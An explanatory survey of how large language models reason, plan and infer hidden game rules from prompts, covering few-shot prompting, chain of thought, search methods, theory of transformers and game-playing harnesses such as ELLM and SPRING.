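# Few-shot reasoning by large language models: planning and inferring the rules of games

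## What it means to reason, plan and infer rules from a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text, called the prompt. It reads the prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The computation depends on numbers called weights, which training automatically adjusts until the model predicts a very large body of text well. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so users have to put their instructions and any new information in the prompt. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

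In few-shot reasoning, a large language model attempts a multi-step task it was not trained on, given a description in ordinary language and at most a few worked examples. The task may be working out a sum, planning a delivery route or choosing a sequence of moves in a game. Games are well suited to studying this ability because their designers know the true rules, a plan either reaches the goal or doesn't, and researchers can invent new games that no model has been trained on.

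### Examples in place of training

The few-shot claim goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's model GPT-3. At the time, developers usually adapted a trained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant changing its weights through further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead kept the weights fixed and wrote a prompt containing some solved cases of the task, often with a short description, followed by an unsolved case for the model to complete. They called the test zero-shot if the prompt had no solved cases, one-shot if it had one, and few-shot if it had as many as the context window would hold, which was usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. They called the underlying process in-context learning, because the model adapts its output to the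 examples in its context, and the adaptation lasts only while those examples are in the prompt.

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The best fine-tuned model working from memory alone scored 60.5%. GPT-3 did worse than that model on other tests, including Natural Questions, where it scored 29.9% few-shot against 36.6%.

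Results on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, suggest that examples help partly by showing the model which task it faces. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, though the prompts without examples also used a different format. The passage alone doesn't indicate that it must end after exactly one more word. Several fill-in-the-blank examples make this clear, but one apparently does not.

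Brown and colleagues did not settle whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. A bug in their filter also left some test material in the training data, a problem known as contamination, and retraining the model would have cost too much. According to their analysis, the effect was small on most tests. Both problems are more serious with games.

GPT-3 mostly answered straight away, whereas later models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Developers now use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to produce reasoning models, which do this at length. Context windows have also grown. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 70 text games with unstated rules, and several of those models had windows of a million tokens, nearly five hundred times GPT-3's. A window that size can hold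 every move and result of most complete games, so a model can in principle work out the rules from the context alone.

### A game as states, actions and rules

A formal description makes it possible to say exactly what a player knows and lacks. The version here follows Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*. A state s is everything about the game at one moment that bears on what can happen next. At step t the player chooses an action a from a set of available actions, and a transition function T gives the state that follows:

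s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

A goal test G(s) equals 1 if the state s counts as a win and 0 otherwise. The player does not necessarily see s. What reaches the player is an observation o, which may leave part of the state out. Each separate fact about T, such as "a wall stops a moving player", is a transition rule, and a rule that nobody states to the player is an implicit or hidden rule. (In games of chance, T gives probabilities for the next state instead of a single one.)

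The five-cell game is about as small as a game can be while still having a hidden rule and needing a plan. The player starts in cell 2 of a row of five. Cell 1 holds a key, cell 3 is marked ~, and cell 5 has a door. The actions are L (left), R (right) and G (grab). Each time the player enters cell 3 with the key, L and R swap effects. The player wins by entering cell 5, which requires the key.

The state needs three numbers, s = (p, k, c): the player's cell p, whether the player holds the key (k = 1) or not (k = 0), and whether the controls run normally (c = 0) or swapped (c = 1). The game starts at (2, 0, 0). T then works as follows. A press of R moves the player one cell to the right if c = 0 and one to the left if c = 1; L does the reverse. If the move would leave the row, or enter cell 5 with k = 0, nothing changes. If the move ends in cell 3 with k = 1, c flips. Pressing G in cell 1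 sets k to 1, and elsewhere it does nothing. G(s) = 1 exactly when p = 5. (The letter has two uses: G alone is the grab action, G(s) the goal test.)

The screen shows the row, the player and the key, but not c. A player standing in cell 2 with the key sees the same picture whether the controls are normal or swapped. The technical name for this arrangement is a partially observable Markov decision process. Battleday and colleagues describe their games this way, and in some of them, too, several states produce the same observation. Their rules are also similar to this game's. In one game, standing on a ~ triples the length of a bridge; in another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order of the goals.

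### Planning with known rules, and finding unknown ones

In planning, the player knows T, G(s) and the starting state, and looks for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a winning state. The player can search for one without pressing anything, because T gives the result of every press. Researchers in automated planning usually write the problem in PDDL, a standard formal notation for actions, states and goals.

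For the five-cell game the search is tiny, since only 14 states are reachable. L G R R L L wins:

| Press | Cell afterwards | Key | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | no | normal |
| L | 1 | no | normal |
| G | 1 | yes | normal |
| R | 2 | yes | normal |
| R | 3 | yes | swapped |
| L | 4 | yes | swapped |
| L | 5 | yes | swapped |

No shorter plan exists: the player needs one step to the key, one press to pick it up and four steps to the door.

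In rule inference, by contrast, the player does not know T, G(s) or both, and has to infer them from a history of observations, actions and the observations that followed. Suppose a player knows everything about the five-cell game except the swap. The obvious plan is L G R R R R, which would win if the controls never changed. It fails at the fifth press, after which the player expects to be in cell 4 but is in cell 2.

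Two rules could explain that surprise. The mark may have swapped the controls, or it may send back anyone who tries to leave it to the right with the key. Pressing L distinguishes these rules, because the player moves right into cell 3 under the first and left into cell 1 under the second. In the actual game, pressing L moves the player into cell 3 and swaps the controls back. Pressing R twice then takes the player to the door, for a win in eight presses. The order of moves also affects what the player notices. Someone who had walked over the ~ before fetching the key would have seen nothing happen, and might well have dismissed the mark as decoration.

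In planning, a press only makes progress toward the goal. When the rules are unknown, as Zeng and colleagues point out, it also supplies evidence, and the most informative press may not be the one that moves toward the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) divides the work in *ARC-AGI-3*, its benchmark of games without instructions, into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. In the notation above, exploration means choosing actions for the evidence they bring, modelling means estimating T, and goal-setting means estimating G(s), which the player is also not given. Modelling produces a world model, the agent's working account of how its environment responds to actions. Rule inference doesn't require exploration when somebody else has recorded the history and the player only has to explain it.

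Inferring rules and planning can fail separately. The plan L G R R R R is correctly worked out but based on the wrong T. Another player might describe the swap correctly and still lose track of which way the controls run on the way to the door. Both appear in a results table as failed attempts.

### The harness

A language model produces only text, so to play a game it needs other software, called a harness, to pass it the screen and turn its answer into a key press. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness to include everything around the model that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores information, how observations come back and when a run stops.

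Battleday and colleagues used a minimal harness for most of their tests. It sends the model the task description and the opening state, waits for one legal action, applies it, appends the new state to the conversation, and repeats until the game ends. If a game outgrows the context window, the harness cuts the oldest steps, which happened in 6.1% of runs. The model then loses access to any rule that only those steps revealed, unless it has restated the rule since. More elaborate harnesses let the model keep notes in files, write and run programs, or search its own history. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats all of these components as context management, which aims to give the model the material that is useful for the task at every step and none that would mislead it.

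Even how a test handles time can decide a result. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9.0% of 100 small games in real time and 75.0% of the same games when the environment paused. According to the survey, a score therefore describes the whole configuration. Comparing two models tells us little if their harnesses differ.

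### What "without task-specific training" can mean

In 2020 the phrase was fairly clear. GPT-3 had learned to predict text, and nobody had trained it separately to solve problems. Reasoning models have been through a further stage, which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described in unusual detail. For each question, the model being trained writes a group of answers, 16 in this case. A program gives each answer i a reward r(i), mainly for a correct final result, and then computes how far it stands above or below its group:

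A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then shifts the weights so that answers with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The accuracy of R1-Zero, the first model DeepSeek trained this way, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek's training questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The logic questions included puzzles that require deducing the answer from a list of constraints.

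Unlike GPT-3, every reasoning model has had some training on reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation goes further and argues that these models still depend on task-specific training, with chains of reasoning now taking the place of task data. Transfer experiments are evidence against a strict version of that claim. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a model trained on games drawn as text grids improved more on separate reasoning problems than models trained on mathematics or code did. Practice on one kind of problem evidently carries over to others, so a developer can improve a model's game-playing or reasoning without intending to.

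A weaker claim, that a model has had no training on this kind of game, is hard to establish for current models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 1,827 artificial task environments among its training material, along with 24,667 programming tasks and 50,275 search tasks, and most developers publish less. Such training can help even when the test game is new. In *Witness* (2026), models trained on 22 puzzle games with hidden rules got better at test games whose rules had not appeared in training. Battleday and colleagues speculate that something similar explains the success of recent models on many of their own games. The ARC Prize Foundation has a more direct clue from its older grid puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. Given only the numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's own code, although the prompt mentioned neither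 the colours nor the benchmark. This suggests that the model was familiar with the format, but it does not show that the model had seen the particular puzzles in the test.

The narrowest claim is that the model was not trained on this game, and when that claim is false, the effect is easy to see. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports that frontier models could recite nearly all the steps needed to advance through two classic Pokémon games, but under 30% of the steps for fan-made versions. An agent built on Gemini 3.6 Flash passed several milestones in Pokémon Red but never left the first town in the fan-made Pokémon Brown. The two games may also differ in difficulty, but the gap in recall makes memory the likelier explanation. Hiding a game's name is only a partial remedy. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) withheld the names of 25 public games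 and still could not rule out contamination, since a model might recognise a game from its pictures or from how the game responds. New, private games are a better safeguard, and 49 of the 70 games in DiG-bench are private. The five-cell game would count as new under this narrow claim, but keys, doors and reversed controls are common in video games, and web training data includes descriptions of them.

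Task-specific knowledge can also enter through the harness, the software around the model, with no change to the weights. The ARC Prize Foundation commissioned harnesses from researchers who had seen three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with one of these harnesses and 0.0% without it. On another game it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concluded that a person's strategy, written into the software, accounted for much of the improvement where it happened to fit the game. Its official ranking therefore gives every model no tools and the same short instruction to win the game.

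## How questions and examples in plain language draw out reasoning

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers found several ways to improve a model's reasoning without retraining it. Some changed only the wording of the prompt, and others added a program that ran the model many times. A common test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that each take several steps.

### From worked examples to written steps

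The few-shot prompts of Brown and colleagues paired each example question with only its answer. Such examples helped little on multi-step problems. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, solved 10.4% of GSM8K problems with no examples and 15.6% with eight.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds reasoning to the examples in a prompt. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has after starting with five and buying two cans of three. It explains that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, whereas an ordinary few-shot prompt would give only the answer, 11. The prompt has eight such examples, followed by a new question, such as how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model then writes 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9 and the answer.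 With the ordinary prompt it had answered 27. Adding the reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to about 57% on GSM8K.

The method helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did with plain examples. On problems that need a single step, the method barely improved results or made them slightly worse.

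Wei and colleagues then varied the prompt to find which part of the reasoning mattered. In one version, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed before giving its answer. This did no better than plain examples, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which counts against the idea that the examples merely help the model recall relevant knowledge. The researchers also read 50 chains of reasoning that ended in wrong answers, and 46% were almost right, with one slip such as a calculation error or a missing step.

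One of their tests closely resembles the controls in the five-cell game. A coin starts heads up, several people take turns either flipping it or leaving it alone, and the model has to state whether it is still heads up. When the examples included written reasoning steps, PaLM could handle more turns than the examples contained, although less accurately. It failed on these longer sequences when the examples gave only the answers.

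Examples turned out not to be essential. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used two prompts. The first gives the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out some reasoning. The second repeats all of that and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and the model completes it. They compared several prompts on text-davinci-002:

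| Prompt | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|
| Question only | 10.4% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 40.7% |
| Two examples with reasoning | 41.3% |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 48.7% |
| Eight examples with reasoning, plus the phrase | 51.5% |

Most of the improvement evidently came from getting the model to write steps at all. A five-word phrase was enough to do that, so the model must already have been able to produce such reasoning. Examples added a further eight points, but Kojima and colleagues report that accuracy dropped when the examples were of a different type from the question. The phrase brought no improvement on commonsense questions.

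### Voting, searching and acting

One mistake in a chain of reasoning can make the final answer wrong, so Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model answer each question 40 times. They kept the prompt of worked examples but had the model pick its tokens partly at random, so that the reasoning varied. A program then discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. This raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

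Voting works if correct chains agree more than wrong ones do. If 14 of the 40 chains reach the right answer and the other 26 scatter over a dozen wrong ones, the right answer still wins. The method needs answers that a program can match, which makes it awkward for plans. L G R R L L and L L G R R L L both win the five-cell game (the extra L bumps into the wall), but a simple vote would count them as different answers.

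Sampling whole chains also does nothing about a bad start. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, studied the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. When OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote ordinary chains, about 60% had already failed after the first equation. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches over partial solutions:

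1. It gives the model the remaining numbers and asks for possible next equations.
2. It asks the model to rate each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times over.
3. It keeps the five best partial solutions and repeats the process until each has three equations.

GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 hard games with one chain per game, 9% with a vote over 100 chains and 74% with the search. Even someone who knew the answers and picked the best of 100 chains for each game would have scored only 49%. The model supplied the proposals and ratings, but the program kept track of them and selected what to explore next.

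In all these methods the model learns nothing new while it reasons. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets it act between reasoning steps. The prompt contains human-written transcripts of someone solving a similar task, with thoughts, actions and observations in turn. The model continues the pattern, while a harness carries out its actions and returns the results. A thought only adds text to the context, where the model can use it later. ReAct was the forerunner of many game-playing harnesses. Others, such as SPRING, take the model through a fixed chain of questions before each move.

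Yao and colleagues tested PaLM on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. The model completed 71% of 134 new games with the best of six ReAct prompts, and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for a plain chain of thought. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures with plain chains and for none with ReAct, which let the model look things up. But the model made more reasoning errors with ReAct, and sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

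The thoughts may have contributed little to the ALFWorld result. According to *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), the performance came from the close similarity between the transcripts in the prompt and the test games, and changes as small as swapping in synonyms could reduce it. If so, the model was adapting a solution from its prompt more than working out a plan.

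### Why examples help

Brown and colleagues left open whether examples teach a model a new task or help it recognise one it already knows. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued for recognition. A document usually sticks to one subject and style, so a model in training can predict the next token better if it infers what kind of document it has in front of it. A few-shot prompt is also a kind of document, and the model infers the task that its examples have in common. In symbols:

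p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Suppose a model can do only two tasks, doubling and adding three, and initially gives each a probability of 0.5. For each task, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer and 0.1 to the other task's answer. The prompt contains one example, 3 → 6, followed by the input 5. Both tasks fit the example, so the answers 10 and 8 each get a probability of 0.5. A second example, 4 → 8, raises the probability of doubling to 0.9 and the probability of the answer 10 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A third example, 6 → 12, raises the probability of the answer 10 to 0.89.

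Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden topics of this kind. The networks learned from examples in their prompts and reproduced some oddities of large models. The order of the examples affected the results, and the networks sometimes did worse with a few examples than with none, as GPT-3 did on LAMBADA with one example. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) adds modest support. In its tests of rule-finding, eight worked examples helped when they were as complex as the test problems, while simpler ones made no significant difference.

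The account is hard to refute, though. Nobody knows which tasks a real model distinguishes or what probability it assigns to each, which *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) calls a major challenge. Researchers can therefore make the account fit almost any result by choosing a suitable list of tasks after seeing it.

In the best-known test, from 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave models classification examples with random labels, and accuracy often fell only slightly. This is easier to explain if the models recognize the task than if they learn it from the examples. A list of film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", makes the task obvious even if half the labels are wrong, and the model can then rely on what it knows about reviews.

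Later work narrowed the finding. Kang Min Yoo and colleagues found in the same year that the harm from wrong labels varied widely between tasks and prompts. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed every label, and large models tended to give reversed answers while small ones kept to the usual meanings. So large models do use the pairing of input and label. A defender of the Bayesian account can add "reversed sentiment" to the list of tasks, but this makes the account even harder to refute. The pairing is what matters for hidden rules, because a player can't tell from the look of the ~ in the five-cell game that it swaps the controls.

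### Why written steps help

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A layer works on all positions of the text in parallel. The number of operations that can build on one another is therefore limited by the number of layers, however long the problem is. Suppose a model has to say at once where the player of the five-cell game ends up after L G R R L L. In a single pass it must compute

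s(6) = T(T(T(T(T(T(s(0), L), G), R), R), L), L)

Six presses may be manageable in a single pass, but working through six hundred one at a time would take more layers than any current network has. If the model instead writes the state after each press, such as "cell 3, key, swapped", it only has to apply T once to the previous line to get the next. The text serves as memory, and the model makes another full pass through its layers for each new token.

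According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results tend to place transformers that don't write out steps within a class of problems called TC0. These are the problems that logic circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, including circuits with gates that take a majority vote. *Let Me Think!* (2025) points out that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, such a model therefore cannot directly determine whether two points in an arbitrary network are connected. Planning contains a version of this problem. If the points are the states of a game and the links are its actions, a winning plan exists when a path leads from the start to a winning state.

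Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. The proofs describe a transformer that imitates a computer, using its written tokens to record the machine's state and memory after each operation. If the number of steps may grow as a polynomial in the length of the problem, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits this theorem to William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that allowing even slightly more steps lets transformers solve additional problems. *Let Me Think!* argues that one long chain can do as much as exponentially many short ones, so voting over short chains is no substitute for a long chain when each step depends on the last.

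These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do, and they do not guarantee that training will find that setting. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written steps help on inherently serial benchmarks but not on those within TC0, which fits the theory well. But Amiri, Huang and colleagues note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) that real transformers seem to need written steps even for some problems in TC0. One of these is parity, deciding whether a count is odd or even, which is what the coin-flip test requires.

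A network can also do the extra computation without words, by running its layers in a loop before it writes anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that, with the same number of rounds, such a network can do every deterministic computation that written steps allow.

### Models that reason without being asked

Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning whatever the prompt. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a template that specified only that reasoning should come before the answer, not how to reason. The chains still grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. At one stage in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reflections. A model that can abandon a bad start within one chain has less need for an outside program that does this.

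This changed the advice on prompting. *DeepSeek-R1* states that few-shot prompts consistently worsened the model's results, but gives no figures for this. It recommends describing the problem and the output format instead. OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its reasoning models.

Worked examples can lower a strong reasoning model's accuracy even when a strong model wrote them. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual examples held strong models back because they came from people or weaker models. It gave five open reasoning models solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, choosing for each test question the solutions whose questions were most similar. All five models still did worse than with no examples. On the mathematics competition AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses on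 GPQA, a set of hard science questions, were smaller.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons. Sometimes a model treats a similar question as the same question and copies steps that don't apply, and sometimes it fails to carry over the useful part. In one case the example listed every forbidden pair of neighbours, and the test problem forbade three chosen chairs in a row. The model should have listed the forbidden triples but ruled out pairs instead. Models did better when they first compared the two questions, extracted a general strategy and then solved the new question without seeing the example. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on AIME 2025 from 34% to 48%.

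Examples can still help a reasoning model a great deal. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. It was right 76.8% of the time with no examples and 91.3% with 30. Unlike a competition problem, a review does not contain everything needed to find the right answer. The examples probably helped by showing where the people who labelled the data drew the line between four stars and five.

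Results for small models are mixed. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain instruction to solve the problem step by step with a prompt containing three successful worked solutions. The table gives the percentage correct on MATH500, a set of math problems, and on MiddleMatch, which asks for the name between two others in a list.

| Model | MATH500, instruction | MATH500, examples | MiddleMatch, instruction | MiddleMatch, examples |
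|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 79.8 | 31.3 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 67.7 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 87.5 | 68.1 | 62.0 | 49.5 |

Gemma's gain in mathematics may have little to do with reasoning. Gemma often failed to put its final answer in the required box, and much of the improvement Zhang and colleagues got from automatically written prompts came from fixing this formatting error. On AppWorld, where the model must operate a set of apps over many steps, examples raised all three scores by one or two points, no more than the usual variation between runs.

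### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also examine the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. In 2023 Roee Hendel and colleagues found that examples of a simple mapping, such as apple → red, produce a compact set of numbers that represents the task. When they copied these numbers into a run without examples, the model carried out the mapping. This result fits the idea that examples select a task.

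Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, tested a task closer to learning a game's layout. They placed a fruit on each square of a grid, such as four by four, and gave the model only a list of the fruits along a random walk. A few pairs of fruits then showed a move of two squares to the right, and the model had to make the same move from a new fruit. Earlier work had found that models fail at this. Matsutani and colleagues put complete solved examples before the question, each with the fruits in different places so that the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested.

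To find out why, they trained a simple decoder to recover the grid from the model's internal numbers. The decoder worked about equally well with and without the solved cases in the prompt, so the model was building a map either way. With the solved cases, however, the map shifted to a different part of the internal representation, and erasing it harmed the answers more. A model can thus have an accurate map of a small world but fail to use it, and examples from other worlds can help the model use its map.

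The best-known evidence on planning comes from a 2025 experiment by researchers at Anthropic, recounted in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). They had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model normally ended its second line with "rabbit", and the researchers found internal features for both "rabbit" and "habit" before it had written the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So a model that produces one token at a time can still select a later word in advance and write towards it.

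This is a weaker kind of planning than a game requires. The model chose a rhyme word one line ahead, but it did not have to work out how a series of actions would change a state, or search for a series that obeys given rules. The effect is also not universal. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that the original study found features for a planned word in only about half of its poems. In the 2026 paper's own tests, which covered 8,640 lines, small open models picked the rhyme only when they reached it.

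*What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports signs of planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion weights. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between decoding the coming rhyme from a model's activations and changing the rhyme by altering those activations. Only the second shows that the model uses the information.

*What's the plan?* also divides planning into a forward part, forming the target early, and a backward part, choosing the words in between that lead to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested both in Qwen-3 models. In those with 8 to 14 billion weights, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final word of the second. The researchers then kept the words written leading up to the new rhyme and had the unaltered models finish the line. The unaltered models returned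 to the original rhyme about 60% of the time, so the words in between had done little to prepare for the new one.

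## Getting a game's mechanics from documents and background knowledge

To plan, a player needs the transition function T, or at least a good part of it. A language model can have some of it before the first move. Its training text describes how keys, doors and tools usually work, and a user can put a document about the game in the prompt. A newcomer to the five-cell game would guess from background knowledge alone that the key opens the door and that R moves right. The newcomer would not guess that the ~ swaps the controls, but could learn it from one line in a manual.

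### Household plans that nobody can carry out

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, tested background knowledge on chores such as making breakfast. They used VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 basic actions, such as walking and opening, which combine with the objects in the home to give 47,522 allowed steps. The prompt contained one chore with its list of steps, followed by the name of a new chore, and the model wrote the steps for it. (Despite the paper's title, Brown and colleagues would have called this one-shot.)

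Ten people judged whether each plan would complete the chore, and the simulator checked whether it could run the plan. GPT-3's plans scored 78% for correctness, but only 8% of them ran. Plans written by people scored 70%, and all of them ran. The correctness comparison favors GPT-3, because the people writing plans had to use the simulator's limited vocabulary, while GPT-3 could use any words.

Some plans failed because of their wording. The simulator has no action for "microwave the chocolate milk", and a television has to be switched on rather than opened. Others broke a rule of the simulated world, for example by taking milk from a closed fridge. People reading a plan unconsciously fill in missing steps, like opening the fridge, which may be why they rated the plans so highly.

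Huang and colleagues then translated each step into an allowed one. A smaller language model turns a phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors u and v that point the same way:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A program compares GPT-3's proposed step with every allowed step and adds the closest match to the prompt, so that GPT-3 continues from a step the simulator can run. The program also chooses the known chore most similar to the new one as the prompt's example. With these changes, 73% of the plans ran, but correctness fell to 66%. The matching worked poorly for compound steps such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, and some plans ended early because the simulator lacked a suitable action.

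GPT-3 also had no information about the particular home. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) gave the model information about its surroundings and reported that this raised executability by 310% and correctness by 147% over an earlier method.

### Common sense as a source of goals

Much of the later work uses Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft that Danijar Hafner published in 2021. As *CrafterDojo* (2025) describes it, the player explores a generated map of 64 × 64 tiles and must manage hunger, thirst and energy while surviving zombies and skeletons. The game has 22 achievements, many of which depend on others. The player needs wood to make a table, a table and more wood to make a wood pickaxe, that pickaxe to collect stone, and so on up to diamond.

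Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, had a language model suggest goals to a separate agent that was learning to play. Their method is called ELLM, and the language model was OpenAI's Codex. The prompt names eight valid verbs (sleep, eat, attack, chop, drink, place, make and mine) and asks for the best actions given what the player sees and owns. Two solved scenes follow:

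| The player sees | The player faces | The player has | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant, tree, skeleton | skeleton | (not mentioned) | eat plant, chop tree, attack skeleton |
| water, grass, cow, diamond | grass | plant | drink water, chop grass, attack cow, place plant |

The prompt ends with a description of the current scene, and Codex completes the list. The suggestions become rewards in three steps:

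1. A program removes any suggestion that the agent has already achieved in this game.
2. After each action, the program writes a short caption of what the agent did, such as "chop tree".
3. It computes the cosine similarity between the caption and each suggestion. If the highest value exceeds a threshold, the agent receives that value as its reward. Otherwise it receives nothing.

The method doesn't change Codex's weights, but it trains the game-playing agent for millions of steps.

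Du and colleagues also made Crafter harder to explore by replacing its 17 actions with 260, mostly combinations of a verb and a noun, including useless ones such as drinking a furnace. Of Codex's suggestions, 64.9% were sensible and achievable. Another 13.6% didn't fit the situation, such as making a table without wood, and 16.4% went against common sense, such as mining grass. The remaining 5.0% were impossible in Crafter, though often reasonable in a game of this type, such as building a house.

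Impossible suggestions did little harm because the agent could never earn a reward for them. Nonsensical ones did more harm because the program gave credit for trying an action in front of the right object, and they made up 32.4% of the goals it rewarded. The agent still unlocked about six achievements per game, compared with fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty and nine for an agent rewarded from a list of the game's valid goals.

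Part of this knowledge came from the prompt. Of the ten different good actions that earned the agent a reward, six appear in the prompt's two solved scenes. Du and colleagues also tried a prompt with only two example suggestions and longer instructions, including one to use knowledge of Minecraft. With this prompt, the share of good suggestions fell to 34.1% and the share of impossible ones rose to 24.5%, but the agent learned about as well as before.

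A missing suggestion can do more harm than a bad one. Codex's suggestions never included making a wood pickaxe, which ten other achievements require. An agent that learns only from the suggestions gets no encouragement to make one.

*Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) combines background knowledge with a little documentation. The test game, built on the dungeon game NetHack, has a key, a locked door and a reward behind the door. The prompt explains the symbols on the screen with entries from a NetHack wiki. In one version, the model works out the subgoals from what it knows of NetHack, then judges whether a given move achieved any of them. The researchers compared the answers with a person's on 256 moves and called the results promising but preliminary.

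### Reading the paper before playing

*SPRING*, by Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023), uses no learning agent. GPT-4 chooses every move and gets the rules from the LaTeX source of Hafner's research paper on Crafter.

1. The paper was too long for most models' context windows, so a program passes it to a language model one paragraph at a time. The model answers whether the paragraph would help a player succeed and whether it describes mechanics or strategies. The program keeps every paragraph that gets at least one yes.
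2. For each of these paragraphs, the model lists the useful information, the objects to seek or avoid, the objectives with their requirements, and the actions with theirs. It then merges the lists and removes duplicates. The result is a summary C, which stays in the prompt throughout the game.
3. At each step, ordinary image-matching software turns the screen into a description d. This gives the distance and direction of the nearest object of each kind, followed by the player's health, food, water, energy and possessions.
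4. GPT-4 answers nine fixed questions. They cover the visible objects and what each requires, the last action and whether it worked, the three most important subtasks, the requirements of the first one, the five best actions, and whether the player meets the requirements for each.
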